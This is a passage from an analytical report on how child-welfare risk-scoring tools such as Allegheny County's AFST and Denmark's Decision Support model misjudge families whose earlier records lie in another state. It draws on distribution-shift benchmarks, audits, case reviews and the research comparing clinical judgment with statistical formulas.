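The choice of model makes little difference for an ordinary empty record, but it can matter a lot for the family in which the man has a record and the three children are unknown to the county. The following invented training data have only two features: whether the alleged perpetrator has earlier referrals, and whether the county already knew the children.

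| | Alleged perpetrator has no record | Alleged perpetrator has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Children known to the county | 1,000 cases, 10% removed | 600 cases, 30% removed |
| Children unknown to the county | 400 cases, 5% removed | No cases |

The Ohio household belongs in the empty cell. A linear model estimates the risk there by adding weights to a constant. Logistic regression, a common linear model, converts the sum to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(−sum)). The constant that fits these data is −2.20, the weight for the man's record is +1.35 and the weight for unknown children is −0.75. The household's sum is therefore −1.60, and its predicted risk is about 17 percent. The weight for unknown children lowers the prediction from the 30 percent that the man's record would otherwise give, because unknown children in the training data were mostly local children with no history.

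A decision tree splits the training cases into groups by their features and predicts the average outcome of the group a new case falls into. With these numbers, a standard tree splits on the man's record first, since that split separates the outcomes best. All the training cases in which the man had a record also had known children, so the tree can't split that branch further on the children, and it predicts 30 percent. A tree that happened to split on the children first would predict 5 percent. Random forests average many trees that begin with different splits, so their prediction would fall somewhere in between.

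A neural network can give almost any answer. Many networks consist of units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, known as ReLU units. Code each feature as 0 or 1 and add to the logistic model one such unit, which outputs

max(0, perpetrator has a record + children unknown − 1)

The unit outputs 0 for all three groups with training cases and 1 for the empty cell. Its weight therefore does not affect how well the network fits the data, so the data cannot determine the weight. The predicted risk for the Ohio household is about 92 percent if the weight is +4 and 0.4 percent if it is −4. Developers usually start training from small weights and penalize large ones, which makes such extremes unlikely with a single unit, but real networks have thousands of units.

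Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove a more general result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. If almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, a ReLU network will assign one answer a probability close to 100 percent, under a mild condition on its weights. The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to yes-or-no features or to months in jail during the past year. They also show that a radial basis function network assigns nearly equal probabilities to all outcomes far from its training data. For two outcomes that means about 50 percent each, which is close to the removal rate at a score of 20. A model that behaved this way would therefore put the family near the top of Allegheny's scale.

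Standard tests do not show how a model fills an empty cell, because the test cases come from the same population as the training cases. The three best methods that Allegheny's developers tried ranked test cases almost equally well, but they did not identify the same families as low-risk. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the 2019 low-risk rule would have covered 4.1 percent of referrals with LASSO scores, 2.8 percent with random forest scores and 2.9 percent with XGBoost scores. Courts later removed a child in 7.6, 5.9 and 4.4 percent of those referrals, respectively. The methods could differ more on families unlike any in the test data, but the published comparison has no results for such families.

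### Experiments with moving models between places

Several studies have trained models on people in one place and tested them on people in another. When the two places are states, everyone answers the same survey questions. These experiments therefore measure how much populations differ when the records are equally complete, which is an easier problem than predicting outcomes for a family whose history is missing.

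In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built prediction tasks from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, using data from all 50 states and Puerto Rico for 2014 to 2018. One task used ten features to predict whether a working person earned more than $50,000. They trained boosted decision trees on one state, tested them on the other 49 and called the results "unpredictable" because accuracy could rise or fall. Separate models for each state had an overall accuracy of 82.8 percent, compared with 81.7 percent for a single national model.

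Another of their tasks, predicting whether people aged 18 to 35 had the same address as a year earlier, hints at whether a model could recognize newcomers from ordinary features. Guessing that nobody had moved was right 73.6 percent of the time, and the best model, which used 21 features, was right only 75.7 percent of the time. Most such moves are presumably local, and accuracy is a crude measure when one answer is so common, but the result suggests that age, work and family details are a poor substitute for asking people whether they have moved.

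Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 tasks. For each task they held back one kind of person or institution during training and then measured the loss of accuracy on it. These are some of the losses for the best boosted-tree model:

| Prediction | Held-back group differs by | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
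|---|---|---|
| Income of employed adults | Region | −1.3 |
| Food stamp receipt | Region | −2.4 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | −2.6 |
| High blood lead in children | Household poverty | −5.1 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability | −14.5 |
| Student's next answer correct | School | −34.5 |

The regional losses are small, but the benchmark includes only tasks on which a well-tuned model had a significant loss, so the figures are not averages for shifts in general. Gardner and colleagues found no method that removed the losses. Techniques designed for robustness tended to narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases by doing worse on the familiar ones. Models that were more accurate on familiar cases tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones (correlation 0.81), which suggests that an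 agency can prepare for new populations simply by improving its model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers 22 methods and more than 86,000 model configurations on census and traffic data. They split each loss of accuracy into a part due to different people, P(*X*), and a part due to different outcomes for similar people, P(*Y* | *X*). The change in P(*Y* | *X*) accounted for most of the loss in 87 percent of the 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Where it dominated, a model's accuracy in the place it was trained was a weak guide to its accuracy elsewhere. Gardner and colleagues had tentatively attributed more of the remaining loss in their tasks to P(*X*), but the two benchmarks use different tasks and measure the shift differently, so the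 results need not conflict.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause many of these conditional shifts, and one of their cases supports the idea. An income model trained on 20,000 Californians was 81.7 percent accurate in California and 71.4 percent accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding one feature, how well a person speaks English, raised accuracy to 79.7 percent in Puerto Rico but only to 81.8 percent in California, so a developer testing only on Californians would have had little reason to include it. A marker for families who have recently moved to Allegheny County might seem to add equally little in a test on all referrals, since so few families would have it.

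The problem has not been solved by choosing features that cause the outcome in the hope that causes work the same way everywhere. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested this approach on 16 tasks. Models that used all available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal ones, both in the domains they were trained on and in new ones.

All of these results predate the current generation of tabular foundation models. These large networks are trained on huge numbers of tables, many of them synthetic, and then make predictions for a new table without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks, though two models needed too much computation to run on the largest task. It reports losses on every task,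 ranging from 0.3 to 6 fewer correctly ranked pairs per hundred, although its breakdown includes a few models that improved slightly. The losses were largest when the held-back children differed in household poverty and smallest when the held-back voters came from another region, the same order as for the older models on those two tasks.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests TabPFN, a well-known foundation model, on census income data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, and reports accuracy for the worst-served group as well as the average. Within the same state, average accuracy was 79.6 percent, but accuracy for the worst-served group was 66.8 percent. Moving the model to another state lowered these figures to 78.2 and 64.2 percent, so the drop in the average was much smaller than the gap of about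 13 points that existed before the move. The stronger version of the paper's adaptation method raised accuracy for the worst-served group in the new state to 76.9 percent and the average by a point. Families who have just arrived in Pittsburgh are a small group within one county, and an average over all of the county's referrals could conceal a similar gap in accuracy for them.

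## Evidence on how far missing records distort a score

The figures for interstate perpetrators and unrecorded vaccinations measure how many records are missing, not how wrong the resulting scores are. Researchers could measure that error for newly arrived families by scoring each family twice, once from local records alone and once with the old state's records added, and checking which score better matched what happened to the children. Neither the documentation for Version 2 of the AFST nor the closest studies, from Denmark, New Zealand, Illinois and England, report such a test. The false zeros that reached the AFST in 2016 and 2017 distorted scores in a similar way, though often only mildly.

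Researchers in this field have paid little attention to record coverage. In *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) sorted the predictors in 50 publications into categories such as a child's traumatic experiences, the parents' needs and agency characteristics. None of the categories concerns how much of a child's past the data could have captured. Families who move can also drop out of research samples. For *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) had caseworkers' notes on 277 families at a Midwestern agency, but full results from both of its standard risk assessments for only 133. Some parents had refused the assessments, and others were in jail or had moved to another state.

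### What a missing report costs in a published formula

The effect of a missing report on one child's score is clearest in Denmark's Decision Support model, because its weights are public. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara obtained them through a freedom of information request for *Failing Our Youngest* (2024). The model's developers, inspired by the AFST, wanted to assess all reported children consistently, including those with no previous contact with child protection. They used about 120,000 notifications, the Danish equivalent of referrals, from 2014 and 2015. Two municipalities tried the model on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019.

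The model predicts whether, within 180 days, a child will enter foster care, be the subject of a severe notification or receive a preventive measure such as practical help for the family. Nearly 300 candidate features went in and nine came out: the child's age and eight features about notifications, interventions and placements. For a child with no recent intervention and no notification of the three most serious types, the formula comes down to

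risk = −0.035 + 0.0112 × age + 0.0327 × *n*₁₈₀ + 0.0116 × *n*₉₀ + 0.0279 × *p*₅ − 0.0011 × *p*₁

where *n*₁₈₀ and *n*₉₀ are the notifications in the past 180 and 90 days, and *p*₅ and *p*₁ are the placements away from home in the past five years and the past year. The tool converts the result to a score from 1 to 10, with a tenth of all predictions in each band.

If the mother and her two children had moved to Denmark from abroad instead of to Pittsburgh, the teacher's call would count as one notification in both periods. Suppose that two of the five earlier reports came between three and six months ago, and add a two-year-old sibling for comparison.

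| Child's age | Local records only | With the missing history |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Risk 0.031, score 2 | Risk 0.097, score 5 |
| 8 | Risk 0.099, score 5 | Risk 0.164, score 8 |
| 11, with the foster care placement | Risk 0.132, score 7 | Risk 0.224, score 9 |

The missing history lowers the two younger children's scores by three points each. The 11-year-old's predicted risk falls by more than theirs, but the score falls by only two points because the upper score bands cover wider ranges of risk.

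The loss also depends on how far back a model counts events. If the latest report had come seven months ago, the formula would not count it for any child, including one who had always lived in Denmark. The 8-year-old would score 5 with or without the foreign records, and the 11-year-old would lose one point, for the placement. Version 2 of the AFST counts referrals over a full year and some placements over 548 days, so more of the history it uses can be missing for a newcomer. Without the AFST's weights, nobody can convert the Danish losses into points on Allegheny's scale.

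Age matters about as much as history in the Danish formula. Being six years older adds 0.067 to a child's risk, and two reports from three to six months ago add 0.065. A 17-year-old who has never been reported scores 8, while a newborn who has also never been reported scores 1. During the trial, a two-year-old referred for suspected neglect scored 1. The social worker had rated the child's risk at 9 and kept that rating after seeing the tool's score.

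Hansen and colleagues conclude that the child's age alone produced the score of 1, since any recorded history would have raised it to at least 2. The tool apparently did not count the referral that prompted the assessment. But the empty record explains only part of the gap between 1 and 9. Under the published weights, a two-year-old would need five notifications within 90 days to score 9. Even a notification of physical or sexual abuse would raise the score only to 8.

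Hansen and colleagues found no research showing that older children are at higher risk because of their age. They suspect the model learned to link older age with higher risk from the way reports accumulate. Danish authorities receive more notifications about older children, and the training data contained only children with at least one notification. Young children may also be unable to tell anyone what is happening to them. A low score for a toddler could therefore reflect how little time others have had to notice a problem.

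A toddler's short record is easier to account for than a newcomer's missing one, because the data include the child's age. A flexible model could learn that an empty record is weak evidence of safety at age 2 and stronger evidence at age 12. The Danish formula cannot make this distinction, because it adds the same amount for a notification at every age. Allegheny's features include nothing that identifies newcomers as reliably as age identifies toddlers.

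The audit shows exactly how the formula treats zeros, but not how often the resulting scores were wrong, because Hansen and colleagues did not have the training data or the evaluation results. They found that the developers had standardized the features before separating the test and training cases, which lets information leak between the two and can make a model look better than it is. The developers have since built a new version with XGBoost, and the audit does not cover its weights. According to Ratner and Schrøder, none of Denmark's four attempts to build child protection models reached full implementation.

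### How much relatives' records help at a first report

*Using family network data in child protection services* (James, McLeod and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of missing family links across New Zealand. It used a government database of 826,309 people and nearly five million relationships between them, such as "mother of" or "sibling of". Social workers had entered these relationships during visits and investigations. When a child was first reported, the database often held few or none of that child's relationships, even if it held a long record on the child's brother.

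The researchers simulated what the agency could have seen if its database had been linked to birth records. They backdated each relationship between parents, children, siblings and half-siblings to the birth of the younger person. They left the dates of events unchanged, so a finding of abuse against a father counted only if the agency had made it before the report in question. Then they fitted logistic regressions with and without the backdated links.

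The models predicted whether, within two years, the agency would confirm that a child had been maltreated, hold a family conference or make an agreement with the family, or refer a later report for investigation. The table shows how often the best four-predictor models ranked a child who had one of these outcomes above a child who had none.

| Reports about a child | Relationships as recorded at the time | With backdated family links |
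|---|---|---|
| First report (200,770) | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Later reports (913,088) | 63.6% | 65.3% |
| All reports (1,113,858) | 65.0% | 67.2% |

The links helped most at the first report, when the child's own history was almost always empty. They added 4.2 correctly ranked pairs per hundred then, compared with 1.7 at later reports.

These averages include many children whose relatives had no history to find. James and colleagues also looked at first reports in which another child in the family already had a serious intervention or a finding of maltreatment. With relationships as recorded, these children made up 10 percent of the sample, and their rate of the predicted outcome was 5 to 10 percentage points above average. With the backdated links, the group grew to 20 percent of the sample and its rate was 10 to 15 points above average. So for many children, the agency already held records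 that indicated higher risk but had not linked those records to them.

The simulation probably overstates somewhat how much the links improve prediction. Social workers often recorded relationships only after a serious event, such as a referral or an intervention, and the models were built to predict some of those same events. A child whose case did not progress might have had a brother with a long record, but no social worker would have visited and recorded the relationship. Backdating therefore gives more links to children whose cases later became serious. James and colleagues left out the total number of relatives because of this kind of bias and considered their remaining measures less prone to it. Real birth records would include families that no social worker ever visited, so a trial using those records could find a smaller gain.

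A New Zealand child reported for the first time and the children newly arrived in Pittsburgh all have no personal history on file. The model has little information about any of them, but the zeros in the New Zealand child's record are usually true, while those in the Pittsburgh children's records are false and so give the model wrong information as well. The gain of 4.2 pairs therefore cannot be used to estimate how much the Pittsburgh children's missing records reduce the model's accuracy.

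Linking Pennsylvania's birth records also would not help much with a mother and children who were all born elsewhere. It could help more when a newcomer moves in with a local man whose other children have been referred, if the agency also records the new household. The New Zealand links covered only blood relatives, and early tests with more distant connections, through two or three relationships, did not improve the predictions.

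The models were also much simpler than the AFST, with at most 12 predictors, and James and colleagues intended them as a demonstration. A tool that already looks up every adult and child named on a referral, as Allegheny's does, may gain less from links. Other things equal, younger children were more likely to have the outcome, the opposite of the age effect in Denmark. A child's short history does not have to produce a low score, and the result depends partly on which outcome the developers choose.

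### The deaths that Illinois's tool did not flag

In the best-known case, missing links may have contributed to a low score for Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old found dead at her home near Joliet, Illinois, in April 2017. The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) had been using Rapid Safety Feedback since May 2016. The tool scored children reported to the hotline from 1 to 100 for their risk of death or severe injury within two years. Semaj did not get a high-risk score, according to a Chicago Tribune investigation quoted in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017). The Chronicle of Social Change reports that Itachi Boyle, also under two, died without a high-risk rating after several investigations.

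Semaj's family had not come from another state. DCFS's *Joint Special Review*, completed a month after her death, lists ten investigations that began before she went missing and involved children who lived or stayed at her address. The first began before she was born. Only one of the ten, an unfounded report of poor supervision, appears to have named her as an alleged victim. Most of the others concerned her seven-year-old brother or the children of relatives who were staying in the house. A system that searched only for reports naming Semaj would have found very little.

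Because investigators kept finding reports about the family unfounded, the state hotline gave each new report a new number, which the reviewers wrote did not lend itself to "linking and understanding history and trends". Callers also gave the mother's first name in different forms. When an anonymous caller reported the household in May 2016, neither the hotline nor the investigator noted that the department had confirmed physical abuse of another of her children a year earlier, possibly because the caller had got the mother's name wrong. During the same investigation, the mother at first said that Semaj was another woman's child.

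The review doesn't give Semaj's score or examine how the tool calculated it. The reviewers suggested extending the tool to families already receiving services at home, as Semaj's was. Seven months later the department dropped the tool, and the director, Beverly Walker, said it "didn't seem to be predicting much".

Reporters then gave several explanations involving the data. Associated Press (2017) cites the Tribune's findings that data entry errors were widespread in two of the cases and that the system did not link many children's investigations to those of siblings or other adults in the home. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) also cites missing information and rules that required the department to erase unfounded allegations. Officials planned to change how they linked investigations and considered seeking a law to let them keep unproven allegations.

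The company that built the tool also blamed the data. In Eckerd Connects' *Response to Chicago Tribune story*, a spokesperson says that DCFS had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied and that more accurate information would have produced different results. This explanation suited the company because it shifted the blame from the model to the department. A simple test would have been to correct the two children's records, run the model again and compare the scores. None of these accounts reports such a test, so it is unknown how much the errors lowered either child's score.

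The tool also gave more than 4,100 children a probability of death or serious injury of 90 percent or more, and 369 of them, all under nine, received 100 percent. Eckerd replied that the 4,100 were less than 3 percent of more than 150,000 cases, and that the scores measured how closely a child matched past cases of death or severe harm. It conceded that the wording on the department's portal had been confusing. According to DCFS OIG's *OIG Annual Report 2018* (2018), the department referred some families for services at home with a 99 percent probability attached but provided no additional funding for them. Missing records alone would not explain such high scores, so the tool probably had other faults.

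Caseworkers who worked with families at home also lacked information on some cases because the state had expunged or purged it, according to a 2019 review by Chapin Hall, a research center at the University of Chicago (Capitol Fax, *DCFS study reveals huge systemic problems*, 2019). In both Semaj's case and that of the family newly arrived in Pittsburgh, an agency had investigated before, but a later search under the child's name might not have shown it. Illinois held most of Semaj's history in its own files, so better linking could have recovered what the state had not erased, but Allegheny County can't link the Pittsburgh family's earlier records until another state sends them.

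### How much models miss with the records they have

Predictive risk models also miss many children whose records are on file, so a missed child does not prove that a record was missing. In 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research organization, published the results of an 18-month trial with four local authorities. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* describes how the researchers used three to seven years of each authority's data to build models for eight outcomes, such as whether a child whose case had been closed would be referred again within 12 months and then need formal intervention. They built four versions of each model to test whether text from social workers' reports improved the predictions, and how well the models performed when trained only on earlier cases, as they would be in real use.

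On average, the models missed four out of five children who went on to have the outcome, and six out of ten of the children they flagged did not have it. At these rates, a typical model would flag about 20 of every 100 children who had the outcome, along with about 30 who did not. None of the models met the researchers' minimum standard, that at least 65 percent of flagged children should have the outcome.

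Community Care's account does not link the misses to missing records. Some of the children may have moved from another area, but others may have had full records with no warning signs. Adding text improved some models and made others worse, so a note such as "family known to services in previous area" may not make up for the missing data, though the trial did not test such notes separately.

The English results also limit how many additional children a model could miss because of absent records. If a model flags only 20 of every 100 children who will have the outcome, losing their histories can make it miss at most those 20 as well. A more accurate model flags more of these children, so it could miss more of them when the records are absent.

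The miss rate also depends on where an agency sets its cutoff. The English models either flagged a child or did not, so a child just below the cutoff counted as a miss. In Allegheny, the effect of a missing history depends on the score the family would otherwise have had. Under the 2024 rules, a drop from 16 to 13 would leave the newly arrived family above the low-risk limit of 12, but a drop from 14 to 11 would make closing the referral the default.

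## How the model's error differs from a screener's error

Suppose the missing history lowers the newly arrived family's top score from 14 to 11, so the low-risk message appears. The screener who took the teacher's call also has a nearly empty file from the Data Warehouse, but the teacher may know that the children enrolled only last month. Asking where they went to school before would explain the empty file, and a call to that state's child welfare agency could turn up the five reports and the foster care placement. The supervisor might also catch the gap. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Allegheny's supervisors can send back a report that contains too little to decide on, so that the screener can call the reporter again.

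The AFST has no comparable step and calculates its score from whatever the databases return.

### The broken-leg argument

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl discussed facts that a formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl retell his best-known example in a 1996 article. A sociologist's formula for predicting who will go to the movies on a given night gives Professor X an 84 percent chance of going on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to keep relying on the 84 percent. Researchers leave such facts out of their formulas because each one is so rare, but there are many different ones, and together they may affect a sizable number of cases.

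The example is persuasive because the cast is plainly visible and its effect on the person's plans is almost certain. Grove and Meehl object that people who predict human behavior for a living are seldom this sure of either a fact or its effect. A parole board might want to override a formula because a prisoner seems remorseful, but it can't be sure that he is, or that remorse would stop him from reoffending.

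A recent move meets only part of this standard. A screener can easily check when a family arrived, and a recent arrival almost certainly means that the county's databases hold little of the family's past. But it doesn't show that the children are in danger, since many newcomers have no history anywhere. The cast lowers the 84 percent to nearly zero, while the move only removes a reason for trusting the low score. To learn whether the risk is actually higher, the screener needs an answer from the other state.

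Grove and Meehl also discuss the choice of a reference class, the group whose rate a forecaster applies to one person. An insurer can look up the death rate for men of 75, then raise it for a man with a damaged heart valve and lower it if he also walks five miles a day. One traditional rule is to use the narrowest group that still has enough cases for a stable rate. A screener who asks about the move can place the family among newcomers with an empty record instead of all families with one. But the county's documentation gives no removal rate for that narrower group, so the screener has to judge the risk without it.

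### How often experts beat formulas

Research comparing experts with formulas gives reasons for caution about letting a screener overrule the score, even when the screener may know something important. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the book's count of 16 to 20 studies. In all but one, the formula was roughly as accurate as the experts or more so. In a 1996 preface, Meehl put the number of studies at 136, with the experts ahead in no more than 5 percent. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average and substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

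The experts often predicted less accurately than the formulas despite having more information. In one early study, 14 counselors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students. They had the formula's two inputs (high school rank and a test score), other test results, a questionnaire and an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. The formula's average error was significantly smaller than theirs. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction also tended to do worse than the formula alone, although this result was only borderline significant.

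Another study in Meehl's book suggests that the difficulty lies in combining facts. Skilled case readers rated specific factors in clients' first interviews, and a crude formula based on their ratings predicted the clients' later progress fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample of 47. When the same readers made their own overall predictions from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and disagreed with one another. Noticing that a family has just moved is much more like rating one factor than making an overall prediction, so a screener may do it well even if they estimate risk poorly.

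Grove and Meehl use these results to argue against overrides. When the expert and the formula agree, they are equally accurate. If experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they are not, so their overrides must be wrong more often than right.

Grove and Meehl then add an important qualification. Many disagreements have nothing to do with broken legs. Experts also depart from a formula because they give the same facts worse weights, or different weights from one day to the next. Suppose that a formula and an office's staff disagree on 200 yes-or-no predictions, so that exactly one of them is right each time:

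| Reason for the disagreement | Cases | Staff right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff weigh the same facts differently | 180 | 72 | 108 |
| Staff know a decisive fact that the formula lacks | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| All disagreements | 200 | 90 | 110 |

In these invented figures, the formula is right 110 times and the staff 90 times. But an office that followed the formula in the first 180 cases and its staff in the other 20 would be right 126 times. If research confirmed such a pattern, Grove and Meehl would advise experts to override a formula occasionally, and only for clear-cut broken legs. In 1996 they knew of no study on the question.

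Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a way to find cases in which an expert has something to add. They look for groups of cases that a whole class of models cannot tell apart. In such a group *S*, every model *f* in the class satisfies

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ α

where the covariance measures how closely the model's predictions and the outcomes rise and fall together, and α is a small number. If the expert's judgment *J* still rises and falls with the outcomes inside the group, the expert is using something that the models are not. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple linear regression on the expert's judgment then has a lower average squared error than any model in the class, by at least 4 × Cov(*Y*, *J*)², minus a margin of 2α.

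Families with identical inputs are the simplest such group, because every model gives them all the same score and α is 0. Among the 2,000 invented referrals with an empty record, 1,900 residents had a 5 percent risk of removal and 100 newcomers had a 20 percent risk. Suppose a screener asks how long each family has lived in the county and enters 1 for newcomers and 0 for everyone else. By the theorem, the average squared error must fall by at least 0.0002, and it falls by 0.0011, from 0.0542 to 0.0531. The newcomers' predicted risk rises from 5.75 to 20 percent, but the group's average squared error falls by only 2 percent.

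In an experiment on diagnosing collapsed lungs from chest X-rays, Alur and colleagues found that physicians were no more accurate than the algorithms on average. The physicians' judgment could still improve the predictions for nearly 30 percent of patients, and their method could identify those patients in advance. Allegheny County would have trouble running the same test on its screeners because the method is for predictions that do not influence the outcome, and a screener's decision to close a referral affects whether anyone finds out what happened to the child.

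### The errors child protection workers make

A screener could ask about the move but may not think to. In *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work*, Munro (1999) analyzed 45 British inquiry reports on child abuse cases, published between 1973 and 1994. The reports' most persistent criticism was that workers were slow to change their minds. In 14 cases, workers looked into an allegation, decided that the risk was low or that there was no evidence for it, and then investigated further allegations poorly. One social worker found no grounds for concern about a girl named Leanne White and then ignored reports from two other sets of neighbors.

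Workers were most skeptical of evidence that contradicted their existing view. Ten of the inquiries discussed what children had told social workers. Seven children either denied being abused or blamed an accident, and the workers believed all of them, although the inquiries concluded that at least six had been lying. The workers didn't believe the other three children, who said they were being abused and were telling the truth.

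Workers also overlooked older facts in favor of recent and vivid ones. Sixteen reports (36 percent) criticized workers for failing to use a family's history, and in eight cases social workers had not looked at their own files. Munro attributes this to memory, because people recall an emotional interview more easily than a dull written record. A screener with the same habits would focus on the hunger and the dirty clothes, and might never ask where the children lived last year.

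Different workers can also reach different conclusions from the same facts. Munro cites research by Birchall and Hallett, who found wide differences within and between professions when people assessed the same written descriptions of child abuse. Case conferences still tended to end in agreement, which Munro attributes partly to pressure to conform. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) asked 12 parents and social workers whether pairs of cases deserved the same prediction, and found little agreement in most scenarios. That study concerned fairness and included parents, so it is only weak evidence about how much screeners disagree on risk. Fatigue probably adds to the inconsistency at a busy hotline.

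Inquiries examine cases that ended badly, so Munro's percentages do not show how often workers make these mistakes overall. Even in this sample, a quarter of the reports criticized nobody, and 42 percent cleared or praised the social workers. Many of the workers had also followed a family for months, while a screener may decide after a single call. At a hotline, a screener's reluctance to revise a first impression probably does the most damage when somebody reports the same family again.

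### Five differences between the errors

The table compares a model that has no feature for record coverage with a screener who overlooks the family's move.

| | Model | Screener |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Nothing happened" and "nothing was recorded here" produce the same inputs | The screener does not ask, or disregards the answer |
| Consistency | Every family with the same inputs gets the same score | The error depends on the screener, the caller and the day |
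| Visibility | The score looks like any other low score | The notes may show that nobody asked |
| Correlation across offices | Offices that share the model share the error | Errors differ, except where offices share training or procedures |
| Correction | One change can apply to all later cases | Training and supervision have to reach each worker |

Schneier and Sanders (2025) draw a similar contrast in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, though mainly about large language models. They write that human errors cluster around topics a person knows little about and often come with an "I don't know", while the language models of the time made errors that seemed random, and made them with complete confidence. A risk score for a newly arrived family comes with the same unwarranted confidence, but the error repeatedly affects one kind of family instead of occurring at random.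 One of their remedies, asking a language model the same question in several ways and combining the answers, would not help here because the AFST would return the same score each time.

Many safeguards against human error depend on a second person noticing what the first missed. In Allegheny that person is the supervisor, who has the screener's write-up and the same score. A low-risk message that reassures the screener may also reassure the supervisor, so the supervisor's review is less independent than it looks.

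Screeners are more likely to catch the gap when several of them deal with the family separately. Suppose each screener has a 40 percent chance of overlooking the move, and three screeners each take one call about the family over several months. If they err independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. The out-of-state history is missing from the model's score all three times. But Munro's findings suggest that the later screeners might adopt the first one's opinion, in which case the chance would be well above 6.4 percent. The model has an advantage here because each call adds to the number of local referrals, which should tend to raise the score even if the first screener thought the family was fine.

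Sharing a model spreads its error over a larger area, which in Idaho is the whole state. Models built separately by each county will have different weights, but they will all lack the newcomers' earlier records, so a low score from a second model would do little to confirm a low score from the first. In their X-ray experiments, Alur and colleagues found that human judgment added substantial value in cases where several models agreed.

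Once somebody has found the model's error, it should be easier to correct than the habits of a whole workforce, provided that the necessary data exist. British inquiries reached the same findings for two decades, and Munro cites a complaint that they had made no lasting impression on everyday practice. She recommends a technique that worked well in a psychological experiment, in which people had to think of reasons why their own judgment might be wrong. A screener with an empty file would ask what else could explain it. Munro also warns, in *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection*, that workers hide their errors where organizations punish them, so the organizations have less to learn from.

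### Better on average, worse for newcomers

None of this shows that screeners usually catch a missing history. They can ask where a family used to live, but Munro did not count how often workers asked, or treat families that had moved as a separate group. If British social workers sometimes failed to read the files in their own offices, it would be optimistic to expect busy screeners to request files from another state, which may take a long time to arrive. A screener may also make the same mistake as the model and treat an empty file as a sign of low risk. The model's low score would then seem to confirm the screener's impression, although both resulted from the same missing records.

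Asking for information can also introduce errors. Forty percent of the inquiries reported a serious communication error that nobody had noticed at the time. In one case, relatives told the police that a boy might be in danger from his mother's boyfriend and that they could not find him. By the time the message reached a senior social worker, it was about a girl at risk of neglect who was living with her mother at a known address. Agencies in two states could similarly confuse names and dates during a call.

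People also make some errors that a model avoids. Twenty-five of the 45 reports criticized workers for failing to recognize the significance of known risk factors. If a factor is in the model and the county has a record of it, the model includes it in every calculation.

Grove and Meehl would probably want strong evidence before exempting newcomers from a formula. They answer the complaint that a formula from elsewhere may not suit a particular clinic's patients by arguing that a formula with a 20 percent advantage over clinicians can lose 10 percent in a new setting and still do better than they do. They also cite research in which formulas with equal or even scrambled weights did remarkably well. They make an exception when there is a positive reason to think that the patients are extremely unlike those in the earlier studies. Newcomers fit that exception because their records are different,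 even if the families themselves are not unusual. A formula can tolerate poor weights as long as its inputs contain information, but no set of weights can recover a family's five earlier reports when the data show zero.

The results in favor of formulas are averages, so a formula can still fail seriously on one small group. Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of residents' referrals and 50 percent of newcomers', while screeners are right on 70 and 65 percent. If newcomers account for 5 percent of referrals, the model is right 78.5 percent of the time overall and the screeners just under 70 percent. Newcomers would have to make up 40 percent of all referrals for the screeners to match the model's overall accuracy.

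With figures like these, an agency would be right to prefer the model for most referrals, but not to rely on it for a family that arrived last month. A screener can find out when a family moved by asking one question, so the agency could tell staff not to treat a low score as reassuring for recent arrivals, without inviting them to override the model whenever they disagree with it.

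## Whether screeners catch scores that are too low

A falsely low score does harm only if it changes what the screener and supervisor decide. Researchers describe two opposite mistakes people make with such tools. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's recommendation despite available information that would show it to be wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool, usually after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than the person using it.

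In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova divide automation bias into errors of commission, such as a doctor ordering an unnecessary test because a program suggested it, and errors of omission, such as a pilot missing a problem because no warning light came on. Closing the newly arrived family's referral because of a low score would be an error of omission.

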